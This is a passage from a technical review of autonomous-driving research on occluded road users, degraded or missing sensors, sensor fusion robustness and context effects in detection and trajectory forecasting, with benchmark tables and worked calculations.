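In step 2 the hidden cyclist may get a low score because the images contain no evidence of a cyclist, but the version from step 1 can still be kept. The network also outputs whether each agent is currently observable, so the planner could treat a remembered cyclist differently from a visible one. The paper calls the results of steps 1 and 3 the "prior" and "posterior", terms from Bayesian statistics, but the confidence scores are not calibrated probabilities.

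Training this memory requires labels for agents that no sensor could detect. Papais et al. kept the boxes without sensor points, filled gaps in tracks by interpolation, and used a forecasting model to extend tracks that never resumed. To check the method, they hid parts of known tracks and reconstructed them. The average error was 0.14 metres for gaps of up to 2 seconds and 1.11 metres for gaps of 4 to 6 seconds. In the longer gaps, a tenth of the errors exceeded 3.2 metres.

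The table shows average precision for visible and hidden agents on the extended dataset.

| System | Training labels | Visible agents | Hidden agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | Standard | 0.415 | 0 |
| SparseDrive with steps 1 and 3 added | Standard | 0.413 | 0 |
| SparseDrive | Extended | 0.403 | 0.021 |
| SparseDrive with step 1 added | Extended | 0.406 | 0.126 |
| BeyondSight | Extended | 0.421 | 0.249 |

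BeyondSight scores 0.249 on hidden agents, a large gain over the 0.021 that SparseDrive scores when trained on the same labels. The paper's headline result is a rise from 0 to 0.249, but the SparseDrive version in that comparison was trained on labels that left out hidden agents, so it could hardly have scored above zero. Neither the memory nor the new labels helped much alone. A larger image network raised BeyondSight's standard detection score from 0.427 to 0.506 but its score for hidden agents only from 0.249 to 0.274, as expected when the images don't show the agent.

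The scoring allows larger position errors for hidden agents because their true positions are partly estimates. For a pedestrian walking at a steady 1.4 m/s, the allowed error grows by 0.264t + 0.146 × 1.4t metres after t seconds out of view. After 2 seconds, this adds about 0.9 metres, raising the nuScenes limit from 2 to 2.9 metres and the loosest limit from 4 to 4.9 metres. On a narrow street, an error of 2.9 metres can put a pedestrian in the wrong lane.

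#### Effects on the planned path

Across the whole validation set, the planned path was on average 0.54 metres from the one the human driver took, compared with 0.61 metres for SparseDrive. Papais et al. also selected 600 samples in which a hidden moving agent would come within 12 metres of the ego vehicle's plan over 4 seconds. On these samples, the error fell from 0.64 to 0.56 metres and the collision rate from 0.163 to 0.08.

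These results are weaker evidence than the detection scores. Path accuracy improved by about the same amount on the 600 samples (8 centimetres) as on the full set (7 centimetres), although memory of hidden agents should matter most on the 600. If the collision rates are percentages, as elsewhere in the paper, 0.163% of 600 is about one collision and 0.08% is about half of one, averaged over three time horizons, so the apparent halving is based on a few events at most. The test was also open-loop, meaning the software planned from recorded data and never controlled the car, so it can't show whether BeyondSight would have avoided a crash.

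#### False objects

Memory also creates entries for agents that aren't there. The paper's supplement gives the results by how long an agent had been out of view:

| Time out of view | Hidden agents kept | Entries for hidden agents that were false | False entries per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | 62% | 85% | about 6 |
| 2–4 s | 53% | 89% | about 8 |
| 4–6 s | 35% | 98% | about 49 |

The main text nevertheless reports that BeyondSight adds no false positives under the official nuScenes rules. This is probably because most of the false entries have low confidence, and extra boxes at the bottom of the ranking barely affect average precision. Papais et al. expect a later confidence filter to remove entries for agents that have left the scene. But a filter strict enough to remove six false cyclists may also remove the real one, and a planner that braked for all seven would brake far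 too often.

The benchmark also assumes that hidden agents keep moving smoothly. It excludes sudden stops and turns that software couldn't infer from what remains in view. The front section of the articulated bus that Cruise's car hit slowed while out of sight, so a good score would not show that a system could handle that case.

### Inferring agents that were never in view

Software can sometimes infer a hidden agent from how others behave. If the car in the next lane brakes before a crosswalk, someone may be crossing in front of it, but the driver may instead have braked for a parking space or a queue ahead.

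*Don't double it* uses Waymo's motion data to test two models that rely on such clues. The models place points 1.5 metres apart across the hidden areas and estimate whether each point holds an agent. Because almost all points are empty, the older model, SceneInformer, was trained with a loss that gave occupied points a weight of 50. This penalised missed agents much more than false alarms, so the model marked whole clusters of points as occupied. Its precision was 0.0184, meaning that about one in 54 of the points it marked as occupied was correct. The newer model, MatchInformer, avoids most duplicates by matching predictions to agents one-to-one during training, as many newer detectors do.

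Ordinary accuracy is misleading because so many points are empty. Suppose one of 100 points holds a car, and a model marks that point and nine others. It has found the only car and labelled 91% of the empty points correctly, but nine of the ten points it marked are empty. The paper therefore uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for random ones and 0.30 in this example.

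The next table gives MCC with a tolerance of 2 metres. The occlusion level is the probability that nearby road users block the ego vehicle's view, not how much of any one object is hidden. Path error is the average distance over 4 seconds between the true path and the best of several MatchInformer forecasts.

| Occlusion level | SceneInformer MCC | MatchInformer MCC | Path error, hidden agents | Path error, visible agents |
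|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.78 m | 0.24 m |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.81 m | 0.29 m |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.84 m | 0.33 m |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.86 m | 0.37 m |
| 100% | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.88 m | 0.40 m |

MatchInformer's MCC falls by 30% from the lowest occlusion level to the highest, and the path error for visible agents rises by two-thirds. The scores for hidden areas combine agents that were in view earlier with agents that never were. The paper illustrates the difference with two scenes, each with one hidden car of each kind. Both models marked the previously visible car in both scenes, but in one scene neither marked the car that had never been in view. Two scenes are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that the combined score overstates how well the models find agents that have never been in view.

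### Picking out the hidden agents that matter

Most hidden agents don't affect what the ego vehicle should do. *What's Hidden Matters* (Chahe, Naes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models can identify the ones that do. These models take images and text and answer in words. In one scene, a flatbed lorry at the kerb hides most of a truck that is preparing to pull out of a construction site.

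To rank hidden agents, Chahe and colleagues ran a learned planner with and without them. The planner outputs probabilities for where the ego vehicle will be at each future moment. A standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the Kullback-Leibler divergence (D), gives a score for the whole scene:

PKL = Σ D(plan given all agents ‖ plan given visible agents only)

The sum runs over the moments in the planning period. An agent's importance is the amount by which PKL falls when that agent is added to the planner's input. If PKL is 5 with the truck hidden and 1 after it is added, the truck's importance is 4. Adding a parked car behind a hedge might leave PKL at 5, so the car's importance would be zero.

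The benchmark consisted of the 1,000 training scenes and 250 test scenes with the highest PKL. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the reference answers after receiving the hidden agent's true class and position. The tested models had to name the agent's class, the visual clue, the camera that showed it, the object in the way, the type of occlusion, the priority level and the direction. Without extra training, the best of 18 models averaged 0.440 across these seven answers. After training on the 1,000 scenes, the best averaged 0.594.

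Accuracy varied widely between the answers that make up the average. The best trained model named the right class in 74% of cases but chose the right one of eight directions in only 50%. On priority, the answer closest to the purpose of the study, its accuracy was 55.6%. Four other results on priority were exactly 54.8%, and their F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) match those of a model that always gives the most common priority level. The best model therefore did barely better on priority than a fixed answer would have.

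The test was easier than real driving in two ways. An agent counted as hidden if less than 40% of it was visible, so some "hidden" agents were partly in view. Every test scene also came from a group selected for important hidden agents, so the results don't show how often a model would raise a false alarm in an ordinary scene. The scores measure agreement with GPT-5, and the researchers checked only some of its answers by hand. No planner used the models' answers to drive, and Chahe and colleagues name such a test as the next step.

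### Stopping distance near a blind spot

A car can avoid hitting someone it has never detected if it can stop within the distance it can see to be clear. For speed v, delay t and braking rate a, the distance it needs is:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

If a car starts braking after a 0.3-second delay and slows at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs 2.4 + 4.6 = 7 metres to stop from 8 m/s (18 mph), close to the Waymo's speed in Santa Monica. From 11 m/s (25 mph), it needs 3.3 + 8.6, or about 12 metres.

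If a child steps out 9 metres ahead, the car travelling at 8 m/s stops 2 metres short. The one travelling at 11 m/s covers 3.3 metres before it starts to brake, has 5.7 metres left, and hits the child at √(121 − 2 × 7 × 5.7) ≈ 6.4 m/s, or 14 mph, which could cause serious injury. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the slower car needs 10.4 metres to stop and hits the child too.

A planner can solve the formula for a safe speed. With the dry-road figures and 5 metres of clear road before the gap, the limit is about 6.5 m/s, or 15 mph.

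### Planning for the worst case

A person or vehicle needs time to get from a hidden area into the car's path, so the car doesn't have to slow down for every hidden area. Planners can account for this with a forward reachable set, which contains every position an agent could reach within a given time. If a hidden vehicle could be travelling at up to 10 m/s, after 4 seconds it could be anywhere up to 40 metres beyond the edge of the hidden area. The planner can ignore it if the car's path doesn't cross that stretch of road within those 4 seconds.

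*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that accounts for imaginary "phantom vehicles" at blind junctions. The planner calculates a risk from the length of the hidden area and the places a phantom could reach, then converts that risk into a speed limit. Below the upper risk threshold, the limit falls linearly as the risk rises. For example, if the limit were 10 m/s at the lower threshold and 3 m/s at the upper one, a risk halfway between them would give a limit of 6.5 m/s.

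The planner keeps two paths ready, each with its own speed limit: one that makes progress and improves the view, and a safe fallback. Both begin with the same short stretch, so the car can start moving and still switch to the fallback if a real vehicle appears. Zheng and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a one-tenth-scale car. The method assumes that the sensors correctly identify free space and that phantom vehicles keep to the middle of their lane at constant speed. Glare could cause the sensors to misidentify free space, and the method would need a different kind of phantom to account for a child running out between parked cars.

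The main objection to worst-case planning is that it can bring traffic to a halt. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* points out that a vehicle that requires certainty may be unable to move until it has full information about the hidden area. Milder caution also lengthens trips. Driving past 50 metres of parked cars at 6.5 m/s instead of 11 m/s takes about 3 seconds longer, which adds about two minutes to a trip past 40 such rows.

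### Planning with probabilities

One reply is to accept a small, explicit risk. The planner in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* keeps the probability of avoiding a collision, Ψ, at or above 1 − ε, where ε is the risk that its designers tolerate. To estimate Ψ, the researchers simulated many approaches from each combination of position p and speed v and counted the share without a collision. When Ψ falls too low, the planner must choose an acceleration u that satisfies:

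(dΨ/dv)u + (dΨ/dp)v ≥ −0.2[Ψ − (1 − ε)]

The left side is the rate at which safety changes as the car changes speed and gets closer to the crossing. In a hypothetical example where ε is 0.1, Ψ is 0.85 and the speed is 8 m/s, the right side is 0.01, so safety must rise by at least 0.01 per second. If each extra metre per second of speed lowers Ψ by 0.05 and each metre closer lowers it by 0.01, the condition becomes −0.05u − 0.08 ≥ 0.01. The car must therefore brake at 1.8 m/s² or harder.

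The researchers tested this in the driving simulator CARLA, where a parked truck hid pedestrians who walked out at random times. The table shows the travel time and the share of 50 runs without a collision for two of the starting conditions.

| Method | From 180 m at 2 m/s | From 120 m at 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic planner | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s |
| Brakes whenever there is any risk | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s |
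| Always stops at the crossing | 96%, 34.6 s | 96%, 28.8 s |
| Reachable sets | 94%, 38.3 s | 90%, 29.2 s |
| Learned driving model (TransFuser) | 53%, 33.8 s | 70%, 19.1 s |
| Holds a set speed | 100%, 32.7 s | 74%, 9.3 s |

The probabilistic planner took about half as long as the most cautious method from the farther start, and a quarter less from the nearer one. From the farther start, though, holding a set speed led to no collisions and took only 6 seconds longer. With 50 runs, the difference between 98% and 100% is one collision. In theory, the reachable-set method should have avoided every collision, and the paper attributes the method's failures to an inaccurate model of the car's motion.

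The larger problem is the tolerated risk, ε, which was 0.1 or 0.05 in these runs. That would allow a collision on every tenth or twentieth pass, and a real vehicle would need a far lower limit. Showing by simple simulation that the risk is below one in a million, with 95% confidence, takes about three million runs without a collision for a single combination of position and speed. The planner's probabilities also came from the same pattern of pedestrians it was tested on, whereas on a real street nobody knows exactly how often someone steps out from behind a particular truck.

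### Learned risk maps

*Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* presents a risk map, learned from data, that estimates which hidden areas are dangerous. For each spot on the road, the map combines how much traffic is likely to pass there with how likely that traffic is to meet the ego vehicle. The planner adds a penalty of R × v² at each point of its path, where R is the risk and v the speed, so halving the speed at a point cuts the penalty there by three-quarters.

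Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few near-collisions with hidden vehicles, so the researchers generated more by placing imaginary vehicles in the hidden areas. A generative model steered these vehicles towards the ego vehicle while keeping their movements plausible. In 100 Waymo test scenes, the smallest time to collision averaged 7.72 seconds with the full method and 4.91 seconds with the same network trained only on the recordings. It averaged 4.37 seconds with a planner based on reachable sets and 3.59 seconds with one that ignored hidden agents.

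On the paper's risk score, which multiplies risk by speed along the path, the reachable-set planner did better, at 0.30 compared with 0.68 for the learned map. The paper suggests that this reflects how slowly that planner drives. Slower driving might also explain the learned map's longer times to collision, because slowing down can by itself increase time to collision. The paper reports no travel times, so its results don't show whether learned maps reduce the delay that critics of worst-case planning object to.

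## Experiments on lost and degraded sensors

In the occlusion experiments, the sensors worked properly but another object blocked their view. Glare, dirt or a loose cable can also make the system miss a child standing in the open. To measure the effect of such faults, researchers delete or corrupt part of the data from a recorded drive, run a trained model on the damaged version, and compare the model's score with its score on the original data.

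### Where the sensor data meet

Fusion means combining data from several sensors. Most fused detectors use cameras mainly to identify objects and lidar mainly to locate them. Most of the benchmarks below leave out radar.

In early fusion, software attaches image information to individual lidar points, and one network processes the enriched points. If the lidar fails, the image information has nothing to attach to. In midway fusion, a separate network turns each sensor's data into a grid of learned features laid out as if seen from above, and the model merges the two grids before looking for objects. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, describe midway fusion as the mainstream approach. In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and software merges the finished object lists.

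The TransFusion detector first proposes objects from lidar and then refines them with image features. *CrossRay3D* (2025) points out that this two-stage design fails when lidar is absent, even if every camera is working.

### How a missing input produces a normal-looking list

Suppose the child from the bus example is now standing in plain view beside the bus, and the car uses midway fusion. Real models store hundreds of values per grid cell, but a simplified one might hold a single value c for camera evidence and a single value l for lidar evidence. It calculates the confidence score as:

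score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 3c + 4l − 4

The bus reflects many laser pulses, so c = 1 and l = 2, which gives a score above 0.99. The child reflects only a few, so c = 1 and l = 0.6, which gives 0.80. Then the front camera goes dark and c drops to 0 for both. The bus still scores 0.98, but the child scores 0.17. If the software discards detections below 0.3, its list now includes the bus, with a high score, but not the child.

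In this calculation, c = 0 can mean that a working camera found nothing or that a dead camera recorded nothing. Training only on complete data doesn't teach a model to tell these cases apart. The output format doesn't change either, because the network's last layers always produce boxes, classes and scores. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) note in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that even fusion methods built to tolerate a bad sensor can mask the degradation without identifying the faulty sensor.

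Losing some of a lidar's beams leaves fewer points on each object. Beams 1.3 degrees apart are about 45 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so two or three of them hit a child 1.2 metres tall. With every second beam gone, only one or two do. Ding and colleagues tested the effect of losing beams on nuScenes with BEVFusion, a widely used midway-fusion detector. Its mean average precision (mAP, here on a scale of 0 to 100) fell from 68.5 with all 32 beams to 56.9 with 16, 55.8 with 8, 47.3 with 4 and 11.3 with 1. The first halving lowered mAP by 11.6 points and the second by only 1.1. Lost detail alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so part of the first drop probably occurred because the model had not been trained on lidar points with that spacing.

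Sensors can also disagree when each one is working perfectly. If a camera image is 0.2 seconds older than the lidar scan and a cyclist is crossing at 5 m/s, the two sensors place the cyclist 1 metre apart. The model may then output two weak detections, or one in the wrong place. A knock to a sensor mount has a similar effect. In *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rotated the sensors relative to each other by up to 3 degrees. A 3-degree rotation shifts an object 30 metres away by about 1.6 metres, enough to make a pedestrian on the pavement appear to be in the road.

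In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in performance with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with the benchmark's error measures. BEVFusion's NDS fell from 70.3 to 42.4 under the most severe spatial misalignment and to 46.8 under the most severe temporal misalignment.

### Missing cameras and missing lidar

Essl and colleagues also removed each type of sensor completely. The table gives mAP on nuScenes.

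| Detector | Both | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |

In every case, losing lidar did more harm than losing all six cameras, and it left BEVFusion almost useless. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a smaller gap in the same direction for a detector trained with sensors randomly switched off. The detector kept 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without lidar.

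Missing information explains only part of these losses. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) collects results in which detectors designed for one type of sensor score 65.1 with lidar and 37.0 with cameras. BEVFusion scores lower than these detectors when it loses the other sensor's input. Essl and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They froze the networks that process each sensor's data and retrained only the part after the merge. The lidar-only score rose from 56.4 to 64.5, so the frozen lidar network had been producing useful information that the rest of BEVFusion couldn't use without camera data until it was retrained.

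Losing only part of the lidar's view also sharply reduces detection accuracy. When Ding and colleagues cut the view from 360 to 180 degrees, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 68.5 to 31.0, although its cameras still covered the full circle. The cameras compensated very little for the missing lidar data on the uncovered side.

Losing one of six cameras lowered BEVFusion's mAP by a comparatively small 4.4 points, to 64.1, but this score averages over every direction. If the missing camera covered a sixth of the objects and mAP behaved like a simple average, the loss in that camera's sector, which for the front camera contains the road ahead, would be about 26 points.

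### Faults that affect both sensors

The first large benchmarks mostly dealt with one type of sensor or one fault at a time. RoboBEV corrupted camera images and Robo3D corrupted lidar data. A 2023 benchmark tested 3D detectors on synthetic versions of 27 common corruptions, including weather, sensor noise and misalignment. MultiCorrupt, from 2024, focused on detectors that fuse cameras and lidar. Later benchmarks reuse many of these simulations and also combine faults.

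Ding and colleagues applied heavy fog, snow and motion blur to the lidar, to the cameras, and then to both at the same severity. These are the resulting losses for BEVFusion, in points of mAP from a clean score of 68.5:

| Corruption | Lidar | Cameras | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 5.2 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Snow | 3.7 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 12.1 |
| Motion blur | 10.9 | 4.3 | 15.2 | 17.7 |

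Each joint loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses. When only one sensor is degraded, the clean one can partly compensate, and that compensation is lost when both are degraded. A benchmark that corrupts one sensor at a time will therefore understate the effect of real weather.

MSC-Bench likewise found that two hardware faults, lost cameras and incomplete lidar echoes, had little effect on the six detectors it covered when they occurred separately, but did substantial harm together. A high score on clean data was also a poor guide to robustness. Is-Fusion had the best NDS on clean data, 74.0, and kept 62.1% of it on average across the 16 corruptions, while CMT started at 72.9 and kept 67.2%. Among four models that build road maps from sensor data, the most accurate on clean data kept the smallest share of its score. Snow reduced all four to an mAP between 19 and 24.

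### Occupancy models

Detectors depend more on lidar than on cameras, but some occupancy models don't. *OccStress* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that fuse both sensors and label each cell with a class. Scores are mean IoU over the classes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model and dataset | Clean | Cameras lost | Camera frames lost | Lidar beams lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FusionOcc, nuScenes | 45.4 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 44.4 |
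| SDGOcc, nuScenes | 51.6 | 26.2 | 24.3 | 43.3 |
| EFFOcc, Waymo | 49.6 | 32.6 | 34.4 | 43.3 |

The comparison is fairer than the number of camera draws suggests, because the test can draw the same camera twice. At its three severity levels, it makes 2, 4 or 5 random draws, which on nuScenes removes an average of 1.8, 3.1 or 3.6 of the six cameras. The lidar test removes 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 beams, a similar share at the first two levels and a larger one at the third. However, the remaining beams still cover the full circle, while losing a camera leaves a whole sector without images. The models also have to label what fills each cell, and they probably get most of that information from the cameras.

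These models still rely on lidar. Simulated fog in the lidar data alone reduced SDGOcc's score to 31.9 and EFFOcc's to 29.8. The earlier M²-Occ result, in which the road and vehicles ahead disappeared from the output when the front camera was missing, came from a model without lidar.

Zheng and colleagues then fed the resulting grids into models that forecast how a scene will change over the next three seconds. The best forecaster scored 42.6 when it received the true grids, 23.4 when it received SDGOcc's output from undamaged data, and 21.2 on average when the lidar data were corrupted. Ordinary perception errors thus lowered the score far more than the added corruption did. Damage to the newest grid lowered forecast scores by 17% to 23%, depending on the model, while the same damage to the oldest grid common to all the models lowered them by about 1% at most. A fault is therefore most harmful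 while it is happening, and these forecasters largely recover once good data return.

### Do more sensors give independent backup?

If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of objects and their misses are independent, both miss 1% × 1% = 0.01% of objects, or 1 in 10,000. But if half of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause, such as spray from a lorry that covers both, that cause alone makes both miss 0.5% of objects, or 50 in 10,000. Adding the second sensor then roughly halves the misses instead of cutting them by a factor of 100. Fixing either sensor's separate weaknesses barely helps, because the shared cause still makes both miss 0.5% of objects.

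Independence would also make safety much easier to prove. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than one object in 100 million, testers need about 300 million cases without a miss. If the system has two independent channels and fails only when both do, testers need only show that each misses fewer than one in 10,000, which takes about 37,000 cases per channel. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that without assuming independence, a developer would need to check a system on more than a billion hours of driving.

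The same paper defends the assumption by arguing that although fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, they cause different kinds of errors. A camera may miss a real object, while lidar may report a ghost, a false object created by reflections from particles in the air. Radar works well in bad weather but tends to be misled by metal objects.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, fog also weakens laser pulses and shortens lidar's range, as Possenti and colleagues note, so lidar can miss the same distant pedestrian as the camera. Second, merging the sensors' results involves a trade-off between missed objects and false detections. If the software accepts an object that either sensor reports, independent miss rates of 1% give a joint rate of 0.01%, but the software also accepts every false lidar detection. If it requires both sensors to agree, it filters out most false detections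 but misses 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, of real objects. False alarms can strongly influence a design, as Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking shows.

Possenti and colleagues list many other shared causes. Mud, insects, ice and condensation can cover lenses, lidar windows and radar housings. Vibration can move several sensors out of alignment, and a software timing fault can put all their data out of sync. Faults can compound each other, as when moisture gets in through a cracked lens.

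The networks that interpret the data can be a shared cause as well. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained sets of networks to classify small images. Even networks with different designs, training data and starting weights made errors with a correlation of about 0.60. With p as each network's error rate and ρ as the correlation, the joint rate is:

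p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two networks are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.60, both are wrong about 0.6% of the time, 60 times the rate if their errors were independent. Giving each network a different 2D view of a 3D digit, as a toy version of different sensors, reduced the correlation but did not remove it. Training the networks to make unrelated errors could bring the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. A camera and a lidar differ much more than two views of a digit, so 0.60 is not an estimate for a real car. But the experiment shows that developers have to measure independence rather than infer it from separate training. Berk (2017) describes a statistical method that accounts for such correlation when calculating how much test driving a set of sensors needs.

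Some developers try to make sensors more independent by processing their data separately. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that sensors feeding a single model of the surroundings may overlap in coverage but are not independent, and raises the question of how mud on the front camera would affect such a model. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a design where a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel each build a complete model. This prevents a dark camera from disturbing the lidar's results, as one did in the BEVFusion tests, where both sensors fed a shared network. Heavy snow can still degrade both channels at once, and each channel has to be good enough to drive on alone, which the camera-only scores above suggest is difficult.

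### Training for failure and weighting by quality

The simplest remedy is to switch sensors off during training. Essl and colleagues showed their model each training example three times, with both sensors, with lidar only and with cameras only. When both are present, the model averages their features, and when one is missing, it uses the other's unchanged. Besides the large gains in the table above, this training raised mAP on clean data by 0.5 points but lowered NDS by 0.6. It helped little when sensors were still supplying bad data. Across five kinds of corruption, the model kept 76.8% of its clean NDS, compared with 74.9% for BEVFusion. The model can easily leave out a sensor that has been identified as missing, but it still includes a foggy image in the average at full weight.

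Fusion that weights its inputs by quality addresses this. Ding and colleagues run three branches, one centred on cameras, one on lidar and one on both, and combine their features as:

F = w₁F_camera + w₂F_lidar + w₃F_both

A small network computes the weights, which add up to 1, from the current data. If fog lowers w₁ from 0.3 to 0.05, the camera branch has a sixth of its former influence. This weighting, together with a step that separates what the two sensors have in common from what is specific to each, raised the average share of mAP kept under corruption from 77.4% to 81.7%. The score on clean data also rose, from 68.5 to 69.5. With a single lidar beam, mAP rose from 11.3 to 22.8, which is still far too low to rely on.

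Zhao and colleagues choose sensors separately for each possible object, so a model can use the camera for a distant pedestrian and lidar for a nearby car. Their detector scored 71.1 mAP on clean data and 69.2 in simulated fog, where the best of the other detectors they list scored 61.4. With three branches but no routing between them, it scored only 52.4 on clean data. The fog comparison somewhat favours their design, because they trained its selector on simulated sensor degradation and most of the older detectors had no such training.

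When sensor data is lost briefly, a model can estimate what is missing from earlier frames. Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, added a module that predicts the missing features from six earlier frames and gives less weight to uncertain predictions. They dropped camera and lidar data independently, each 30% of the time, so both were missing in 9% of frames. The CMT detector's mAP fell from 70.1 to 42.9 without the module and to 58.8 with it. The module helped BEVFusion less, raising its mAP with dropped data from 43.3 to 50.6. The detectors stay unchanged and use live data whenever it is available, so performance on clean data should not suffer.

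The module can't reconstruct a child who first steps into the road during the gap in sensor data, and memory of hidden agents has the same limit. Independent interruptions are also easier to handle than simultaneous ones. If each sensor independently drops 10% of frames, both are missing in only 1% of frames, but a shared power or data fault could raise that to 10%.

In these results, robustness lowers benchmark scores on clean data only slightly or not at all. But nearly all of the figures come from researchers testing their own designs, and the scores don't measure the extra computing or the added ways for a selector to choose wrongly.

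### Simulated and real degradation

The fog results show how much the scores depend on the simulator. Ding and colleagues measured an NDS of 65.2 for BEVFusion with heavy fog on both sensors. Essl and colleagues measured 34.5 in their heaviest fog, a corruption they label "camera fog". Both tests used essentially the same model and recordings. Without measurements in real fog, there is no way to tell which score is closer to the model's performance on the road.

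Results from simulated sunlight are even harder to interpret. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the camera-only detector DETR3D scored 34.7 both with and without strong sunlight, while another camera-only detector's score fell from 23.9 to 17.2. A lidar-only detector lost 5.1 points. Real glare can wash out a large part of an image, so it is doubtful that a simulation that leaves a camera-only detector's score unchanged represents the conditions in NHTSA's Tesla investigation.

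Simulations usually add an effect such as rain to a recording made in better conditions, so they can miss other changes that come with it. Rain on a real street leaves water that absorbs laser pulses, reflects headlights and rises as spray behind lorries. In the rain, people also run, carry umbrellas or cross in unusual places. Dirt on a lens stays in the same part of the image for hours, so a model can't fill the gap from the last few frames, as it can after a random dropout.

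The benchmarks also give no failure rate for a car. They typically weight mild and severe corruptions equally, although nobody has established how often each occurs on the road. Possenti and colleagues note that public recordings of adverse conditions mostly cover weather and include few hardware, calibration or software faults. Their toolkit adds 94 simulated faults, including 26 for radar, but these reproduce how a fault appears in the data and do not show how common it is.

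Tests on real hardware are rarer and smaller. *Evaluation of Novel Safety Concepts for Automotive Perception in Real-World Environments*, by Stelzer, Strasser and colleagues, reports a test drive in which the middle of three short-range 3D sensors failed and a walking pedestrian disappeared from the 3D data. The system widened the view of the other two sensors, and the pedestrian reappeared in less detail. It detected the failure because data had stopped arriving for a set time. This check would not detect a dirty window in front of a sensor, because the sensor would keep sending data.

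## Experiments on context and interaction between road users

The occlusion and sensor experiments took information away from the software. Other experiments leave its view intact and change what surrounds a road user. If the software has learned how things on the road relate, its output should change when a relevant neighbour disappears and stay much the same when an irrelevant one does.

### Objects in unusual surroundings

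Detectors use an object's surroundings as evidence of what the object is. Suppose a dim upright shape in a camera image is three times as likely to come from a pedestrian as from a post. At a crosswalk where pedestrians outnumber posts by four to one, the odds of a pedestrian are 3 × 4 = 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. Beside a fast road where posts outnumber pedestrians by fifty to one, the odds are 3 to 50, a probability of less than 6%. Using context this way raises average accuracy, because most such shapes beside fast roads are posts, but it fails when a pedestrian crosses there. A neural network doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but training on ordinary scenes rewards similar behaviour.

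In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos took an object that a detector could recognize from one photograph, pasted it into another, such as an elephant into a living room, and moved it around the picture. Small changes in position could make the detector miss the elephant or label it differently. Adding the elephant also changed the labels of other objects, including some at a distance from it.

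A pasted object has unnatural edges and lighting and may cover part of another object, so the test does not isolate the effect of the object's surroundings. The test also used everyday photographs and detectors from 2018. It shows that a detector's output for one object can depend on another object, but it does not measure how often this happens in street scenes. A learned association of this kind may have contributed to the Tempe crash, but the published logs are not enough to confirm it.

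### Whether predictors use other people at all

Many forecasting models pass information between agents' tracks, and their developers call them "socially aware". Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, tested six such models on recordings of pedestrians. They moved each of one person's past positions by at most 20 centimetres, searching for shifts that made the model forecast a collision with someone else. People rarely walk into each other, so a model that has learned to expect avoidance should still forecast that they will avoid each other after such small shifts.

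On the original data, the models forecast collisions in 7% to 16% of cases. After the search, they did so in 59% to 90%, with average shifts of only 3 to 11 centimetres. This is a worst case, because ordinary measurement errors can be that large but seldom all point in the most harmful direction. For one model, random noise of about 20 centimetres raised the rate from 7.3% to 17.6%, whereas deliberately chosen shifts averaging 4 centimetres raised it to 88%.

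The models had learned something about avoidance. When the search assumed that the neighbours' forecasts would stay fixed, it failed in a case where it had previously succeeded, because the model forecast that the neighbours would move out of the way. Under the same shifts, an older model with a hand-written rule that people repel each other forecast collisions in at most 1.3% of cases. But the researchers had designed the shifts to fool the neural networks, and the rule-based model is less accurate on ordinary data.

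*You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) measured how much each input contributed to a forecast's accuracy. Existing models did not rely on information about interactions on popular datasets, but they did on SportVU, which tracks basketball players and where interactions matter more. This suggests that the result on popular datasets came partly from the data. If most people in a dataset simply keep walking, a model can score well using only each person's past motion.

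### Deleting agents that should not matter

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, asked whether forecasts of a car's motion depend on the agents that influence its driving. Five people watched each scene in part of the Waymo motion data and marked every agent that might influence the recording car's driving. An agent counted as "causal" if any of the five marked it, and on average only 13% of agents met this criterion.

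The researchers then deleted all the other agents and ran the forecasting models again. The true path stayed the same, so the forecast should have too. The table shows the error, which is the average distance between the true path and the best of six forecast paths. The last column averages the size of the change in error across scenes, whether the forecast got better or worse.

| Model | All agents | Non-causal agents deleted | Average change per scene |
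|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m |
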